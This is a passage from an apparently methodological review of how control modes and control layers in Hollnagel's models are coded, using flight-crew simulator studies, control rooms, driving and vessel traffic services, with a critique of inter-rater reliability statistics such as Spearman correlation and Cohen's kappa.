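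The table also suggests that a crew can be in more than one control mode at a time. Managing the engines and flying the second approach largely overlapped, yet crew 11 handled the engines opportunistically and the approach in tactical and then strategic control. The label for its approach was that the crew reacted, extended its planning horizon and bought time. The mode seems to describe how a crew handles one activity, and a single rating for the whole flight would have hidden the difference.

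### Action without discussion, and discussion without action

Two labels show what the layer charts add. Crew 1's label for the engines was "evaluation, action, evaluation, action". The pilots assessed the problem, acted, checked the effect and acted again, and the raters judged that the crew had created enough time for itself. Crew 5's label was "discussion and inaction". The pilots talked at length about the engines without settling what state the engines were in or what to do, which used up the time they needed to act.

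Woltjer and colleagues conclude that crews did better when information passed frequently and regularly between the layers. In better crews, the pilots raised a procedure at the planning layer, discussed it and decided at the regulating layer, and someone carried it out. What they then saw on the instruments fed back to the planning layer and could change the plan. Weaker crews made plans that nobody carried out, or noticed things at the lower layers that they did not use in planning.

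Crew 6's use of the autopilot is a small example of following a decision through the control layers. The crew had switched it off before the heading fault, so the pilots never encountered the problem. Later they decided to switch it on again to reduce their workload, did so, and checked how it performed. Crews 10 and 12 disconnected the autopilot when it failed and did not reconsider using it. Their caution was reasonable given the failure, and crew 10 still had one of the best second approaches. Following a decision through the layers may therefore be a good habit but not always necessary.

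The conclusion about exchange between layers is plausible, and it explains why crew 5 could do badly despite so much discussion. But it rests on a reading of the charts, since Woltjer and colleagues don't publish a count of the exchanges. A researcher could count them by pairing each planning decision with any later action on the same subject, then report how many decisions led to an action and how long it took. Two people could check each other's counts, which is hard to do with a label such as "discussion and inaction".

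Crews 10 and 12 met the same failures, so the difference in how much time they had came largely from their own choices. Crew 12 had just enough time to manage the engines, then turned early towards the runway and left itself too little. Crew 10 slowed things down to run its procedures. This pattern fits the contextual control model, in which better control gives people more time. It also means that the 747 results can't show whether having time led to a better mode or the reverse.

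### Amsterdam or Brussels

The main question in the A330 analysis was how crews chose an airport after the lightning strike. Woltjer and colleagues picked out six expert items about anticipation:

- collecting weather information for nearby airports
- discussing the weather before deciding where to go
- not landing at Amsterdam
- continuing to use engine 1 for the approach and landing
- checking how the failures would affect the landing
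- discussing the risk of a go-around.

Four crews met at least four of these items, and all landed at Brussels. Of the five crews that met three or fewer, four landed at Amsterdam, and the fifth, crew 104, tried twice to land there before going to Brussels.

This contrast is weaker than it looks because avoiding Amsterdam is one of the six items. Without it, crew 102 from the higher group and crew 109 from the lower group would tie at three out of five. Including the item also treats avoiding Amsterdam as the better choice, although the scenario's designers had deliberately left that ambiguous, since Amsterdam had operational advantages.

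The next table shows the anticipation items and the raters' counts of activities on three layers, with the highest-scoring crews first. The ratios are calculated from the counts because Woltjer and colleagues rounded theirs unevenly. They report a ratio of 0.2 for crew 109 and 0.25 for crew 110, although both crews have 5 goal-setting and 19 planning activities.

| Crew | Anticipation items met (of 6) | Goal setting | Planning | Regulating | Goal setting ÷ planning | Regulating ÷ planning |
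|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 108 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 102 | 4 | 7 | 36 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 104 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 79 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 109 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 103 | 2 | 3 | 47 | 31 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 107 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 110 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

A ratio is needed because the number of coded activities varied widely between flights. Crew 104 produced 200 across all four layers, while crew 106 produced 28. Crew 104 had twice as many goal-setting activities as crew 106, but far fewer per planning activity.

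Woltjer and colleagues report that crews with higher expert scores did more goal setting and less regulating, relative to planning. The goal-setting claim has some support, since the ratio of goal setting to planning averages about 0.25 for the four higher-scoring crews and 0.16 for the five lower-scoring ones. For regulating, the averages are 0.60 and 0.66, a very small difference given that single crews range from 0.25 to 0.89. The two lowest regulating ratios belong to crew 106, which met every anticipation item, and crew 107, which met two. The claim may be based on the crews' full expert scores, but the article includes only the anticipation items for the A330.

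Even the goal-setting difference could easily be due to chance. Nine crews can be divided into a group of four and a group of five in 126 ways, and in 21 of these, or one in six, the averages differ by at least as much as they do here, in either direction. The counts are also so small that one coding decision matters. If a rater had placed one of crew 106's five goal-setting activities on the planning layer instead, the crew's ratio would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.27.

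### Why the researchers split planning in two

The lower-scoring crews did not always plan less. Woltjer and colleagues compared two five-minute periods, one just after the crew decided to cancel the flight and one just before it made its final choice of where to land. In the first period, 48 per cent of the Amsterdam crews' activities were actions, meaning things done to change the situation directly, compared with 24 per cent for the Brussels crews. In the second, the figures were 38 and 12 per cent. Between the two periods, however, the Amsterdam crews had 90 planning activities and the Brussels crews had 23.

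The percentages are based on very few activities. Woltjer and colleagues describe them as shares of the crews' time, but they match counts of activities, and the Brussels figures work out at 4 out of 17 and 3 out of 26. Crew 104 could also account for much of the 90 if it counted as an Amsterdam crew, as it does in the grouping by score, because it had 93 planning activities over its whole flight.

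To find out what the Amsterdam crews were planning, Woltjer and colleagues reclassified the activities on the two upper layers as short-term or long-term planning. Asking a controller for directions towards a landmark is short-term, because it concerns the present or the near future. Deciding on an airport, which belongs to the goal-setting layer, and asking about the weather there, which belongs to the planning layer, are both long-term.

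When the researchers plotted short-term and long-term planning for each crew, they found no clear pattern. They then grouped the crews by their anticipation scores and described how each group had reached its decision, which led to four strategies, two for each group. In both of the higher-scoring strategies, the crews gathered information early and used it to assess the rest of the flight, but they moved between short-term and long-term planning in different ways.

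The lower-scoring crews went wrong in two ways. Some got stuck on short-term planning. They worked on the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly on limited information, such as the weather there and nowhere else, without considering another airport. Rankin and colleagues appear to place crews 103 and 104 in the first group and crews 107, 109 and 110 in the second.

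If that reading is right, the goal-setting ratio is better at finding crews that get stuck than crews that decide too fast. Crews 103 and 104 have two of the three lowest ratios when crew 107 is included, but crews 109 and 110 have higher ratios than three of the four higher-scoring crews. A crew that immediately picks its home airport has set a goal, and the code doesn't record whether the crew compared that goal with any others.

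The pilots' accounts partly support the description. Rankin and colleagues interviewed each pilot after the flight, then reviewed the video with both together. Few of the crews that landed at Amsterdam had considered any other airport, and they said they chose it because it was their home base. Most of them were surprised by the weather on arrival. The crews that got stuck on short-term plans felt short of time towards the end, while crews that understood their options more fully did not.

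This is better evidence than the charts alone, because it comes partly from the pilots. But Woltjer and colleagues still developed the split after seeing the data, and they looked for strategies within groups already formed by score. The strategies and scores also overlap, because asking about the weather at another airport counts as long-term planning and earns a point for anticipation. Crews that do more of it will therefore tend to score higher by definition. A fair test would apply the finished scheme to new crews, with raters who don't know the scores.

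### A related experiment with a statistical test

Mohrmann and Field's study comes closest to such a test, although it used a different scheme. They coded 23 behaviours in six phases of problem-solving, including short-term and long-term planning. To turn brief remarks into durations, they assumed that a crew stayed in a phase for three minutes after each sign of it, and longer if another sign followed within that time. They chose three minutes because a crew would then be doing about 1.5 things at once on average, which is reasonable for two people.

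Crews tended to score higher if they dealt efficiently with their short-term situation and then spent more time on uncertainties and on plans for what might go wrong. This agrees with the findings from the A330 crews at Amsterdam and Brussels. But with 14 crews and many comparisons, none of these relations stayed significant after correction.

Part of the long-term planning that Woltjer and colleagues heard from their A330 crews may have come from training, if some of those crews also took part in Mohrmann and Field's study. Eleven of Mohrmann and Field's 14 crews had trained in a strategy that separates short-term from long-term planning, and carried a reference card listing its phases. The A330 crews in both studies flew the same simulator in the same project, and neither team makes clear whether any crews took part in both. Any effect of the training might be small, because the training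 alone didn't change the crews' behaviour in the way Mohrmann and Field had predicted.

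## Coding modes and layers in field studies

Flight simulators let researchers put every crew through the same bird strike and score each crew's response. In an ordinary workplace, events happen once and in no planned order, and researchers usually have no list of expected actions to score people against. If one control room plans more than another, the cause may be the people, the organisation or the weather that week. But field studies let researchers observe experienced people doing their own job with their own colleagues, which a simulator can only imitate. Field studies work well for describing how control works in a particular place, but researchers seldom use them to test the predictions of Hollnagel's models.

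### Energy control rooms

Before working on the gas network experiment, Stanton and Ashleigh studied teams in real control rooms at an energy distribution company that was going through major changes (*A field study of team working in a new human supervisory control*, 2000). The rooms all used the same technology, but Stanton and Ashleigh studied some in summer and others in winter. Some teams were less than three months old and others more than ten months. Some were hierarchical, while one was heterarchical, meaning that its members shared authority instead of reporting up a chain.

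The coding scheme had five categories, which Stanton and colleagues define in the later paper on the gas network:

- Planning: activities that need strategic planning and steer the system.
- Awareness: activities that keep the team up to date on the state of the system.
- Sharing: activities that pass on one's own or other people's knowledge of the system.
- Driven: activities that the system forces on the team in real time.
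- Other: everything else.

These categories overlap with control modes and control layers but are not the same as either. Stanton and colleagues later treated planning and awareness as examples of strategic control, and driven activity as reactive. The match is loose, because an operator who watches pressure readings all night is maintaining awareness but may not be looking ahead. Sharing doesn't fit anywhere on the scale of modes, because people can share a plan for next week or a warning about the next ten seconds.

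Teams in the winter study did more planning and awareness activity than teams in the summer one. This could mean that they had better control, but energy use normally rises in winter, so they may have had more to plan for. Each room contributed data from only one season, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the season from that of the room. The result also does not fit easily with a view that Stanton and colleagues attribute to the field study, that the organisation determines how proactive a team is and the demands of the process determine how reactive it is. If winter mainly increases the demands of the process, driven activity should have gone up. One possible explanation is that winter demand is predictable, so teams can plan for it.

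Newer teams shared more information than older ones. Stanton and colleagues suggest that people need to share less as they get to know and trust each other. That is plausible, but members of an older team may also have stopped telling each other things they still need to know, and a count of activities would look the same in both cases. Following one new team for a year would help more than comparing a new team with an old one, because researchers could then compare the drop in sharing with what the members knew.

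The comparison of team structures is the closest this study comes to a test. One of the hierarchical teams did more driven activity than the heterarchical team that Stanton and Ashleigh studied at the same time of year, so the comparison at least controls for season. The later paper generalizes this finding to all hierarchical and heterarchical teams. Because Hollnagel regards strategic control as superior to reactive control, it also suggests that heterarchical teams may perform better. Supporting this inference from theory would take a measure such as operating cost. The heterarchical team did feel that it had a stronger team-working culture, but that does not show how well it ran the network.

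Even a firm result here would be about how organisation affects activity. It wouldn't test the contextual control model's central claim, that the time people feel they have determines their control mode, because the five categories don't include time.

### Indicators of lost control in driving

Driving would suit field studies of control layers, because people drive every day and cars can record much of what they do. Hollnagel and colleagues developed their four-layer model of driving in a project at Saab Automobile that aimed, among other things, to find measures of lost control. They began with what the driver and car together have to achieve. They then used a systematic list of the ways performance can deviate, borrowed from established methods of risk analysis, to propose observable signs of each deviation. They graded the deviations as mild, serious or severe.

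The published procedure does not include the signs or any data from drivers. Some invented examples show how it might work. On the tracking layer, touching a lane marking could be mild, crossing it serious and leaving the road severe. On the monitoring layer, noticing the fuel warning late could be mild and running out of fuel on a motorway severe. A rater could apply rules like these without guessing what the driver intended, which is an advantage over coding control modes.

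The signs would be much easier to collect on some layers than on others. An hour's drive could contain more than 3,600 tracking corrections, each taking less than a second, but only one choice of destination. A researcher can get good statistics on a driver's tracking from one trip, but needs many trips to get equally good statistics on that driver's targeting.

Behavior on one layer can have its cause on another, as when a driver follows too closely because her appointment is now earlier. To find the cause, researchers have to look at the layers together or ask the driver.

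Hollnagel and colleagues also wanted to use the layers to evaluate new equipment. Engineers would first assess a feature on the layer it is meant to help, then look for effects on the others. For example, an adaptive cruise control that holds the gap to the car in front should improve regulating and tracking, but it might worsen monitoring by making the driver less attentive to hazards. An overall driving score could hide that loss by averaging it with the gain. This seems the most practical use of the model for driving, and it would produce a testable prediction for each feature, but they did not try it out in their paper.

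### Ship traffic centres

The maritime work draws on much more data. Many ports run a vessel traffic service, a centre on shore whose operators follow ships on electronic charts and give them information by radio. More than 500 such services operate worldwide. The operators advise the ships' masters, who make the navigational decisions.

Praetorius's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Vessel Traffic Service (VTS)*, which Hollnagel supervised, examined which control modes vessel traffic service work allows. Praetorius and Hollnagel (2014) also reported the study in an article, *Control and resilience within the maritime traffic management domain*. The study drew on 20 maritime professionals: 15 operators, two supervisors and three pilots, all former seafarers with at least two years in traffic services. Praetorius visited three centres for about four hours each and observed a fourth for eight to ten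 hours over two days. She also interviewed seven operators and a manager, and held a two-hour focus group with eight operators who were training to become instructors.

She analysed the material with grounded theory, in which the researcher codes small pieces of data and gradually groups them under broader concepts. These concepts usually come from the data, but she took some of them from Hollnagel's models and used grounded theory to connect them to what the operators said and did. The four modes were therefore available before the analysis began, and the procedure gave her no obvious way to show that a piece of work fitted none of them. In her account of the method, she doesn't mention dividing the observations into intervals or having a second person code them.

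| Control mode | Where Praetorius found it |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Hardly anywhere, since planning rarely reaches beyond the ships already in the area |
| Tactical | In the standard reports that ships make at fixed points, and the set procedures for answering them |
| Opportunistic | In most of the work: operators watch the traffic, recognise patterns from experience and respond to what stands out |
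| Scrambled | In rare moments after a surprise, such as a ship adrift in a fairway, when operators resort to trial and error |

The way the job is set up explains this. One operator told Praetorius, "The work and conditions are controlling you." Ships only have to report 30 minutes before they enter the area, so operators can't see far ahead. Because the information on their screens can be several minutes old, they sometimes act on a situation that has already changed. They also have no authority to organise the traffic, so they have few ways to recover once they lose control.

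This account convincingly explains why operators find it hard to plan. As a measurement, it is closer to CREAM than to video coding, because much of the argument is about which mode the working conditions permit, whoever is on duty.

A different coder could have called much of the work tactical. Operators learn how ships tend to behave in their area and use this to predict what a particular ship will do next. Some pay special attention to "hot spots", where most incidents happen. In Hollnagel and Woods's table, choosing actions from experience is a mark of tactical control. Praetorius emphasizes the short time horizon and the influence of whatever stands out, which points to opportunistic control. The published criteria support both readings.

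The thesis version of the study reports that most of the control was opportunistic. Praetorius and Hollnagel's article, revised after the thesis, describes "a mixture of opportunistic and tactical control". These statements are compatible, but without a count of intervals or activities, readers can't tell how much of each mode there was, or whether the revision changed the finding or just its wording.

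Both versions recommend changes that would bring more tactical and strategic control into daily operations. The thesis suggests giving the service a longer time horizon and a clearer role in the port, and writing the operators' use of hot spots into local procedures. These ideas seem sensible, but they assume that higher modes would make the traffic safer or more efficient, and the study did not compare modes with incidents or delays. Feigh and colleagues' argument that a mode has to suit the time available also applies here. For a service that gets only 30 minutes' notice and stale data, telling operators to plan further ahead could make things worse unless the notice and the data improve first.

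### Who belongs to the system in a port

The finding also depends on where Praetorius drew the boundary of the joint system. She included the operator and the support software, and treated the ships as the process under control. But the ships' bridge teams and pilots plan their routes, often well before they enter the operator's area. If the system included them, it would probably show more strategic control, even though the operators worked the same way.

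A theoretical paper in Praetorius's thesis, written with Fulko van Westrenen, deals with this question of boundaries. It describes four nested systems: a single ship with its bridge team, all the ships in a sector, the sector's traffic together with its operator, and the whole service. The paper calls these systems "layers", but they are groups of people and machines of different sizes, not kinds of activity like the control layers of the extended model. Every bridge team can have good control of its own ship's passage while the traffic as a whole builds towards a jam, because only the service watches all the ships.

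Praetorius also compared ship traffic services with air traffic control, after study visits to two ship centres and a centre that handles aircraft approaching an airport. Traffic management in both fields involves monitoring traffic, keeping vehicles apart, routing them and planning capacity, and an air traffic controller does all four. In a port, the operator shares the monitoring with the ships, the ships keep themselves apart and choose their routes, and pilots and ships do most of the capacity planning. Air traffic controllers also work to a minimum separation between aircraft, which gives them a fixed standard for judging whether an action worked, while ship traffic operators rely on their own judgement. This difference is relevant to Hollnagel's criterion of how thoroughly people evaluate outcomes.

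The comparison suggests that authority affects how far ahead people can plan. It doesn't test the control modes, because it compared the two fields on their ability to learn, monitor, respond and anticipate, and aircraft and ships differ in speed, number and much else. A better test could be done at a single port. If the port began requiring ships to report two hours before arrival instead of 30 minutes, researchers could code the same operators' shifts before and after the change. The contextual control model predicts more tactical control with the longer notice, if the operators feel they have more time. The coders would have to work without knowing which rule was in force, which is possible if someone first removes the reporting times from the recordings.

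### Scoring what people see, decide and do

All these schemes give an activity one category, but an operator may look at one object, make a decision about the whole situation, and then act on another object. In *A framework for describing interaction*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) separate looking, deciding, and acting. Their Joint Control Framework builds on the extended control model and two other ways of describing control by level, one from Jens Rasmussen's work on process control and one from research on situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you).

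The analyst first lists the processes that need controlling and the people and machines that control them, then works out which levels each person or machine can operate on. The analyst then plots events over time on a chart that Lundberg and Johansson call the Score, which has six parallel lines, one for each level. The marks on the chart are perception points (where the operator can get information), decision points and action points.

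| Level | What it concerns | Nearest layer in the extended control model |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | None |
| 5. Effects | The overall goals | Targeting |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs and measures such as congestion | Targeting |
| 3. Generic | General plans and procedures | Monitoring |
| 2. Implementations | Fitting the plan to the present circumstances | Regulating |
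| 1. Physical | Particular objects and their properties | Tracking |

The level depends on what a display or control represents, not on its physical form. Moving a lever is an action at level 4 if the lever tells the automation how to balance two goals. If the lever sets the speed of one vehicle, moving it is an action at level 1, even when the operator does so because of a trade-off she decided on at level 4. In that case the Score shows a gap of three levels between the decision and the action, and the operator has to translate the decision into a speed herself.

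Lundberg and Johansson demonstrate the notation with a landing clearance from an air traffic control tower simulator. The controller goes through three steps, and the numbers below are the levels they assign to each point.

| Step | Perception | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Check the aircraft on the radar | 1: its position and call sign | 6: it is ready to land | – |
| B. Check the wind | 1: the wind reading | 3: whether it suits the plan for the landing | 1: tell the pilot the wind |
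| C. Check the runway and clear the landing | 1: several looks along the runway | 2: whether the runway is clear; then 6: the aircraft can land | 3: give permission to proceed; 1: name the runway |

All the perception points are at level 1, while the decisions are at levels 2, 3 and 6. The controller has to form the larger picture from separate objects, with no help from the equipment. This describes low automation more concretely than a label such as "manual control" because it identifies the steps where she has to interpret the information herself.

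Lundberg and Johansson also interpret the order of the points. They read a perception that comes before the decision, as with the wind, as feedback control. They read one that comes after the decision as feedforward, because the controller already knows what she needs to find out and goes looking for it. Hollnagel's better modes involve more feedforward, so the Score could in principle turn part of the definition of a mode into something a researcher can count.

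Control modes are hard to code because decisions can't be observed directly. A camera or an eye tracker can record the controller looking at the runway, and a microphone can record her clearance, but the analyst has to infer what she decided and when. Step C contains a decision, then several perceptions, then another decision. An analyst who pairs the first decision with the perceptions that follow will find feedforward, and one who pairs the perceptions with the final decision will find feedback. To count modes, analysts would need a rule for which pair to use, and would probably need to replay the recording with the controller to find out what she was thinking.

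The second example is a design for managing heavy drone traffic over a city. The software shows congestion as a heat map. The operator can set a limit on congestion directly, and the automation then grants fewer drones permission to fly. Perception, decision and action are all at level 4, so the operator doesn't have to work across levels. If she doubts the automation's choices, she can overrule it drone by drone, but that moves her work down to level 1. In Lundberg and Johansson's analysis, operators typically have trouble working out the larger consequences of small facts when automation is low-level, and finding out what a summary such as the heat map is based on when it is high-level.

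The Score concentrates on the "joints", the moments when people and machines exchange information or control, whereas the cockpit scheme tries to cover everything the automation does. An analyst using the Score can leave out the thousands of small adjustments and still show which decisions the machine made and which of them the operator could inspect.

One example is from a simulator and the other is a prototype, so neither comes from ordinary work. Lundberg and Johansson wrote in 2020 that they had not validated the framework in a completed design cycle or measured how difficult and slow it is to use compared with other frameworks. They expected long episodes to need special software. The landing clearance takes three steps and produces 13 or more marks, so scoring a whole shift by hand would be a lot of work.

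They also suggest that the automation could track what the operator is doing. When a controller clears an aircraft to land, software could infer that she should have checked the runway first. It could then search its record of where she had looked, and compare the objects she looked at with those its sensors had detected. A researcher could use the same comparison to find clearances that lacked a check, without asking a rater to judge anyone's state of mind. This method works best when an action makes clear what the operator should already have done. Inferring her task from gaze alone is much harder, because different tasks can involve looking at the same things, and operators don't always do the steps in the same order.

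## Whether the measures agree and what they measure

Identifying a control mode takes judgement, unlike reading a log of where an air traffic controller looked. That judgement has to be reliable, meaning that different people give the same material the same codes, and valid, meaning that the codes capture control and not something that resembles it. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, if two raters both coded every noisy team as "scrambled", they would agree perfectly but would have identified only which teams were noisy.

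### Why a correlation is not agreement

Of the three teams that describe most fully how they rated modes from recordings, only Stanton and colleagues give a figure for how well their raters matched. To check the gas network ratings, a second researcher trained in the same scheme coded three of the 24 tapes, chosen at random, and the two sets of codes had a Spearman correlation of 0.793. Stanton and colleagues concluded that readers can have a high degree of confidence in the scheme.

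Spearman's correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 when two raters put the minutes in the same order from the lowest mode to the highest, whatever labels they use. Suppose one rater codes four minutes as strategic, tactical, tactical and opportunistic, and the other codes them as tactical, opportunistic, opportunistic and scrambled. The correlation is 1, although the raters disagree on every minute. The first would describe a team that mostly planned, and the second a team that mostly reacted.

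Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the labels themselves and corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each mode. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement. In its linear form, a disagreement between strategic and scrambled control counts three times as much as one between neighbouring modes.

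In an invented example, two pairs of raters each code 100 minutes. The raters in pair A choose the same mode for 74 minutes and neighbouring modes for the other 26, and neither rater codes lower overall. Both raters use strategic and scrambled for 10 minutes each, and tactical and opportunistic for 40 minutes each. Chance agreement is therefore 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.34, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 = 0.61. In pair B, the second rater codes the same mode as the first for 10 minutes, one mode lower for 80, and two modes lower for 10.

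| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with the same mode | 74 | 10 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The published correlation of 0.793 fits either pair, but two researchers with the same training were probably more like pair A. Because one person coded every tape, a constant shift in the coding wouldn't undo the comparison between conditions, because teams that sat together would still score higher than teams that worked apart. It would change which modes the teams were coded as being in, which would affect any claim that teams mostly worked tactically. Stanton and colleagues also don't explain how the correlation treated the minutes of "no interaction", which have no place in the ranking.

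Kappa can also mislead when one mode dominates. In the Lund trial with fire officers, one group stayed in tactical control for the whole plane crash exercise. If one rater had coded all 12 intervals as tactical, and a second had coded 11 as tactical and one as opportunistic, they would have agreed on 92 per cent of the intervals. Kappa would still have been 0, because the agreement expected by chance would also have been 92 per cent. Researchers therefore do best to publish the full table of both raters' codes, so that readers can calculate any of these figures.

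### How much evidence three tapes provide

Three tapes of about an hour each give some 180 pairs of codes but fewer independent judgements, because neighbouring minutes resemble each other. The 24 teams changed mode 280 times in roughly 24 hours of recording, so about four minutes in five had the same mode as the minute before. Two raters who agree on the mode at the start of a calm spell will record about five matches for one decision.

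Under a standard correction, if each minute's code correlates at r with the next one for both raters, n minutes carry about as much information as n × (1 − r²) ÷ (1 + r²) independent minutes. If r is 0.8, a guess in line with the number of mode changes, 180 minutes are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. The margin of error around 0.793 then widens from roughly 0.73–0.84 to roughly 0.64–0.89.

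That is still generous, because all of those minutes come from three teams. The experiment had four conditions, so at least one had no tape that both researchers coded. If team members in that condition worked apart and said little, nobody checked agreement on the recordings that were probably hardest to code. The p-value of less than 0.001 is only evidence against a correlation of zero, and two people using the same definitions would almost certainly do better than that.

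It would have been better for the second researcher to code five minutes from each of the 24 tapes. This would cover every team and condition in 120 minutes, less than the length of three whole tapes. The researcher would also have to watch what came before each extract, since it is hard to judge a plan without knowing the situation, so the time saved would be less than the difference in coded minutes.

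### Agreement before and after discussion

Woltjer and colleagues report "full inter-rater consensus" on the control layers but give no coefficient. They also don't say how often the two raters who assigned the control modes initially disagreed.

Discussion is a good way to produce codes because it catches slips and makes raters explain their choices. But raters who talk until they agree will always reach 100 per cent agreement, so that figure doesn't show whether other raters would reach the same codes. Only their agreement before discussion is evidence about the coding scheme. In *A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management*, a meta-analysis of research on teams, pairs of coders agreed on 83 per cent of their codes before discussion and on all of them afterwards.

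The coding procedure in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* would suit control layers well. Two coders independently coded a quarter of the conversations, discussed their differences, refined the rules and then coded the rest. They reported a kappa of 0.77 and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

Before they began coding, they also defined the unit as one simple sentence or its equivalent, so a remark that agrees with a suggestion and then asks what to do next counts as two units. Layer coding needs a rule like this even more, because much of the analysis of the A330 crews depends on counts. Two raters could agree on the layer of every remark and still report different numbers of planning activities if one treats a long exchange about the weather as a single activity and the other splits it into six.

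*TEAMs go VR* shows how researchers can check whether one rater consistently scores higher than another. Two raters scored medical teams in ten virtual-reality scenarios, and the study reports two versions of the same statistic. The "consistency" version ignores any constant difference between the raters, as a correlation does, while the "agreement" version is lowered by it. The two were almost identical, at 0.75 and 0.76 for leadership and 0.90 for both on teamwork, so neither rater was noticeably harsher. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. The 95 per cent interval for leadership consistency ran from 0.48 to 0.89, and for one item, about whether the leader gave clear direction, it ran from 0.16 to 0.91.

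Lindbom and colleagues do not report how well raters agree when using the Lund protocol. Its small, concrete questions should help raters agree, but a disagreement on one answer may leave the team's control mode unchanged or, as in the plane crash exercise, shift it by two modes. A test of the protocol should therefore report agreement on the individual answers and on the final mode separately.

### One scale or four states

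Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes sense only if the modes lie on a scale. If they are four different kinds of state, confusing tactical with opportunistic control should get no partial credit, and unweighted kappa is the right statistic. Hollnagel described a continuous dimension with four named regions, but researchers don't always use the modes that way.

The ratings of the 747 crews support treating the control modes as a scale rather than as four separate states. Woltjer and colleagues rated nine crews on two activities each. Of the 18 ratings, only four name a single mode. Four describe a change from one mode to another, and the other ten are mixtures of neighbouring modes, such as opportunistic control with some tactical features. If the raters had found four clearly separate states in the recordings, they wouldn't have needed so many labels in between,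 though vague criteria could have produced the same result.

The criteria sometimes indicated different control modes. Crew 2 had adequate time to manage the engines, which indicates tactical control, but its evaluation was "concrete" and it chose its actions by association, which both indicate opportunistic control. The raters settled on opportunistic control with tactical features. Raters who gave more weight to time, as the theory seems to require, might have settled on tactical control with opportunistic features.

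The Lund protocol's key, by contrast, includes signs that belong to only one control mode. Information seeking rises steadily from scrambled to strategic control, as it would if the modes formed a scale. But a strong signal interrupts a team's plans only in opportunistic control, and following a procedure counts only towards tactical control. A team that improved steadily would start and then stop letting strong signals interrupt its plans, and would take up procedures and then drop them, so the signs do not all rise or fall with a single quantity.

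The modes are best treated as ordered categories with unknown distances between them. Researchers can then use weighted kappa and measure the time spent in each mode, but they should be wary of averages, which depend on those distances.

### Whether different methods would give the same mode

Even if raters agreed perfectly, another method might give the same episode a different control mode. In the invented night shift in the gas control room, several faults occur at once and the written procedures don't cover them. Suppose the crew discussed this kind of trouble at the start of the shift, works through its plan almost in silence, and keeps the pressures within their limits with some gas in reserve.

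| Method | What it uses | Likely mode |
|---|---|---|
| Observer coding each minute | Talk and visible actions | Tactical, or "no interaction" |
| Self-rating after the shift | The crew's memory, including how it ended | Strategic |
| Rule based on logged results | Pressures and reserves | Strategic |
| CREAM | The nine working conditions | Opportunistic |

These methods use different evidence and measure different things. CREAM describes the control mode that the conditions make likely for any crew, while an observer describes the mode of the crew being observed. The two can disagree even when both are applied correctly, so the statement "the crew was in opportunistic control" is incomplete without the name of the method.

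No published study seems to have classified the same episodes by control mode using two separate methods and reported how often the results matched. The closest studies treated one method as correct and looked for measures that predicted its results. Feigh and colleagues used mouse clicks and self-ratings, and Rauffet and colleagues used brain signals and fuel levels.

The Lund protocol could be used to compare observations and questionnaires directly, because the two can be scored separately in its two worked intervals from the plane crash exercise. From minute 25 to 30, opportunistic control ranks first in both. From minute 30 to 35, scrambled and tactical control tie for first in the observations, while opportunistic control still ranks first in the questionnaire. The protocol adds the two together and arrives at scrambled control, which tied for first in the observations but did not rank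 first in the questionnaire.

Part of the mismatch is harmless, because each set of questionnaire answers covers a much longer period than five minutes. But the protocol measures information seeking, comparing alternatives and following procedures through both the evaluator's observations and the questionnaire. In the second interval, the evaluator saw nobody seeking information, while the team reported that over the longer period it had sought what it needed for the moment. The evaluator and the team agreed on procedures. Lindbom and colleagues could have counted such matches over all four sessions without collecting more data.

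*State of science* (Roberts, Webster, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on teamwork, recommends combining self-reports, observer ratings, measures tied to particular events and automatic recordings. This is good advice as long as researchers compare the results before combining them. If one measure is high and another is low, their average looks like a moderate result, and readers can't tell that the measures disagreed.

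### Control, workload and awareness

A measure of control should also differ from measures of things that usually go along with control, most obviously workload. Two operators can be equally busy, one because she is carrying out an elaborate plan and the other because she is chasing alarms, and a good measure of mode would tell them apart. There is little evidence that existing measures can do this, and in the airline rescheduling experiment the students' mode ratings were related to their frustration.

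Researchers could check whether ratings of control mode measure something besides workload by having both observers and operators rate both. If observers' mode ratings correlate more strongly with operators' mode ratings than with the observers' own workload ratings, the mode ratings measure something distinct from workload. If an observer's two ratings correlate most strongly with each other, they probably both reflect a general impression of how the session went.

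Situation awareness is easier to separate from control mode in principle. A crew can understand its situation exactly but have no time to do anything except react. Another crew can plan far ahead from a mistaken picture, for instance by preparing a long flight without knowing that an engine is about to fail. The second crew would count as strategic under Hollnagel's criteria, which require it to choose actions from models and predictions but don't require the models to be right.

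Researchers sometimes treat awareness and control as nearly the same. In *Measuring Temporal Awareness for Human-Aware AI*, Gray, Yong and colleagues had 21 people share their time between tasks and studied how they came to anticipate when events would happen. They describe this "temporal awareness" as an extension, or special case, of situation awareness, and suggest that measures of it could sort people's performance into the four control modes. This could work, since anticipating events is part of looking ahead. But researchers would then be using a measure of awareness to assign the mode, so they couldn't use the result to test whether awareness and control ever diverge.

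### Inferring control from success

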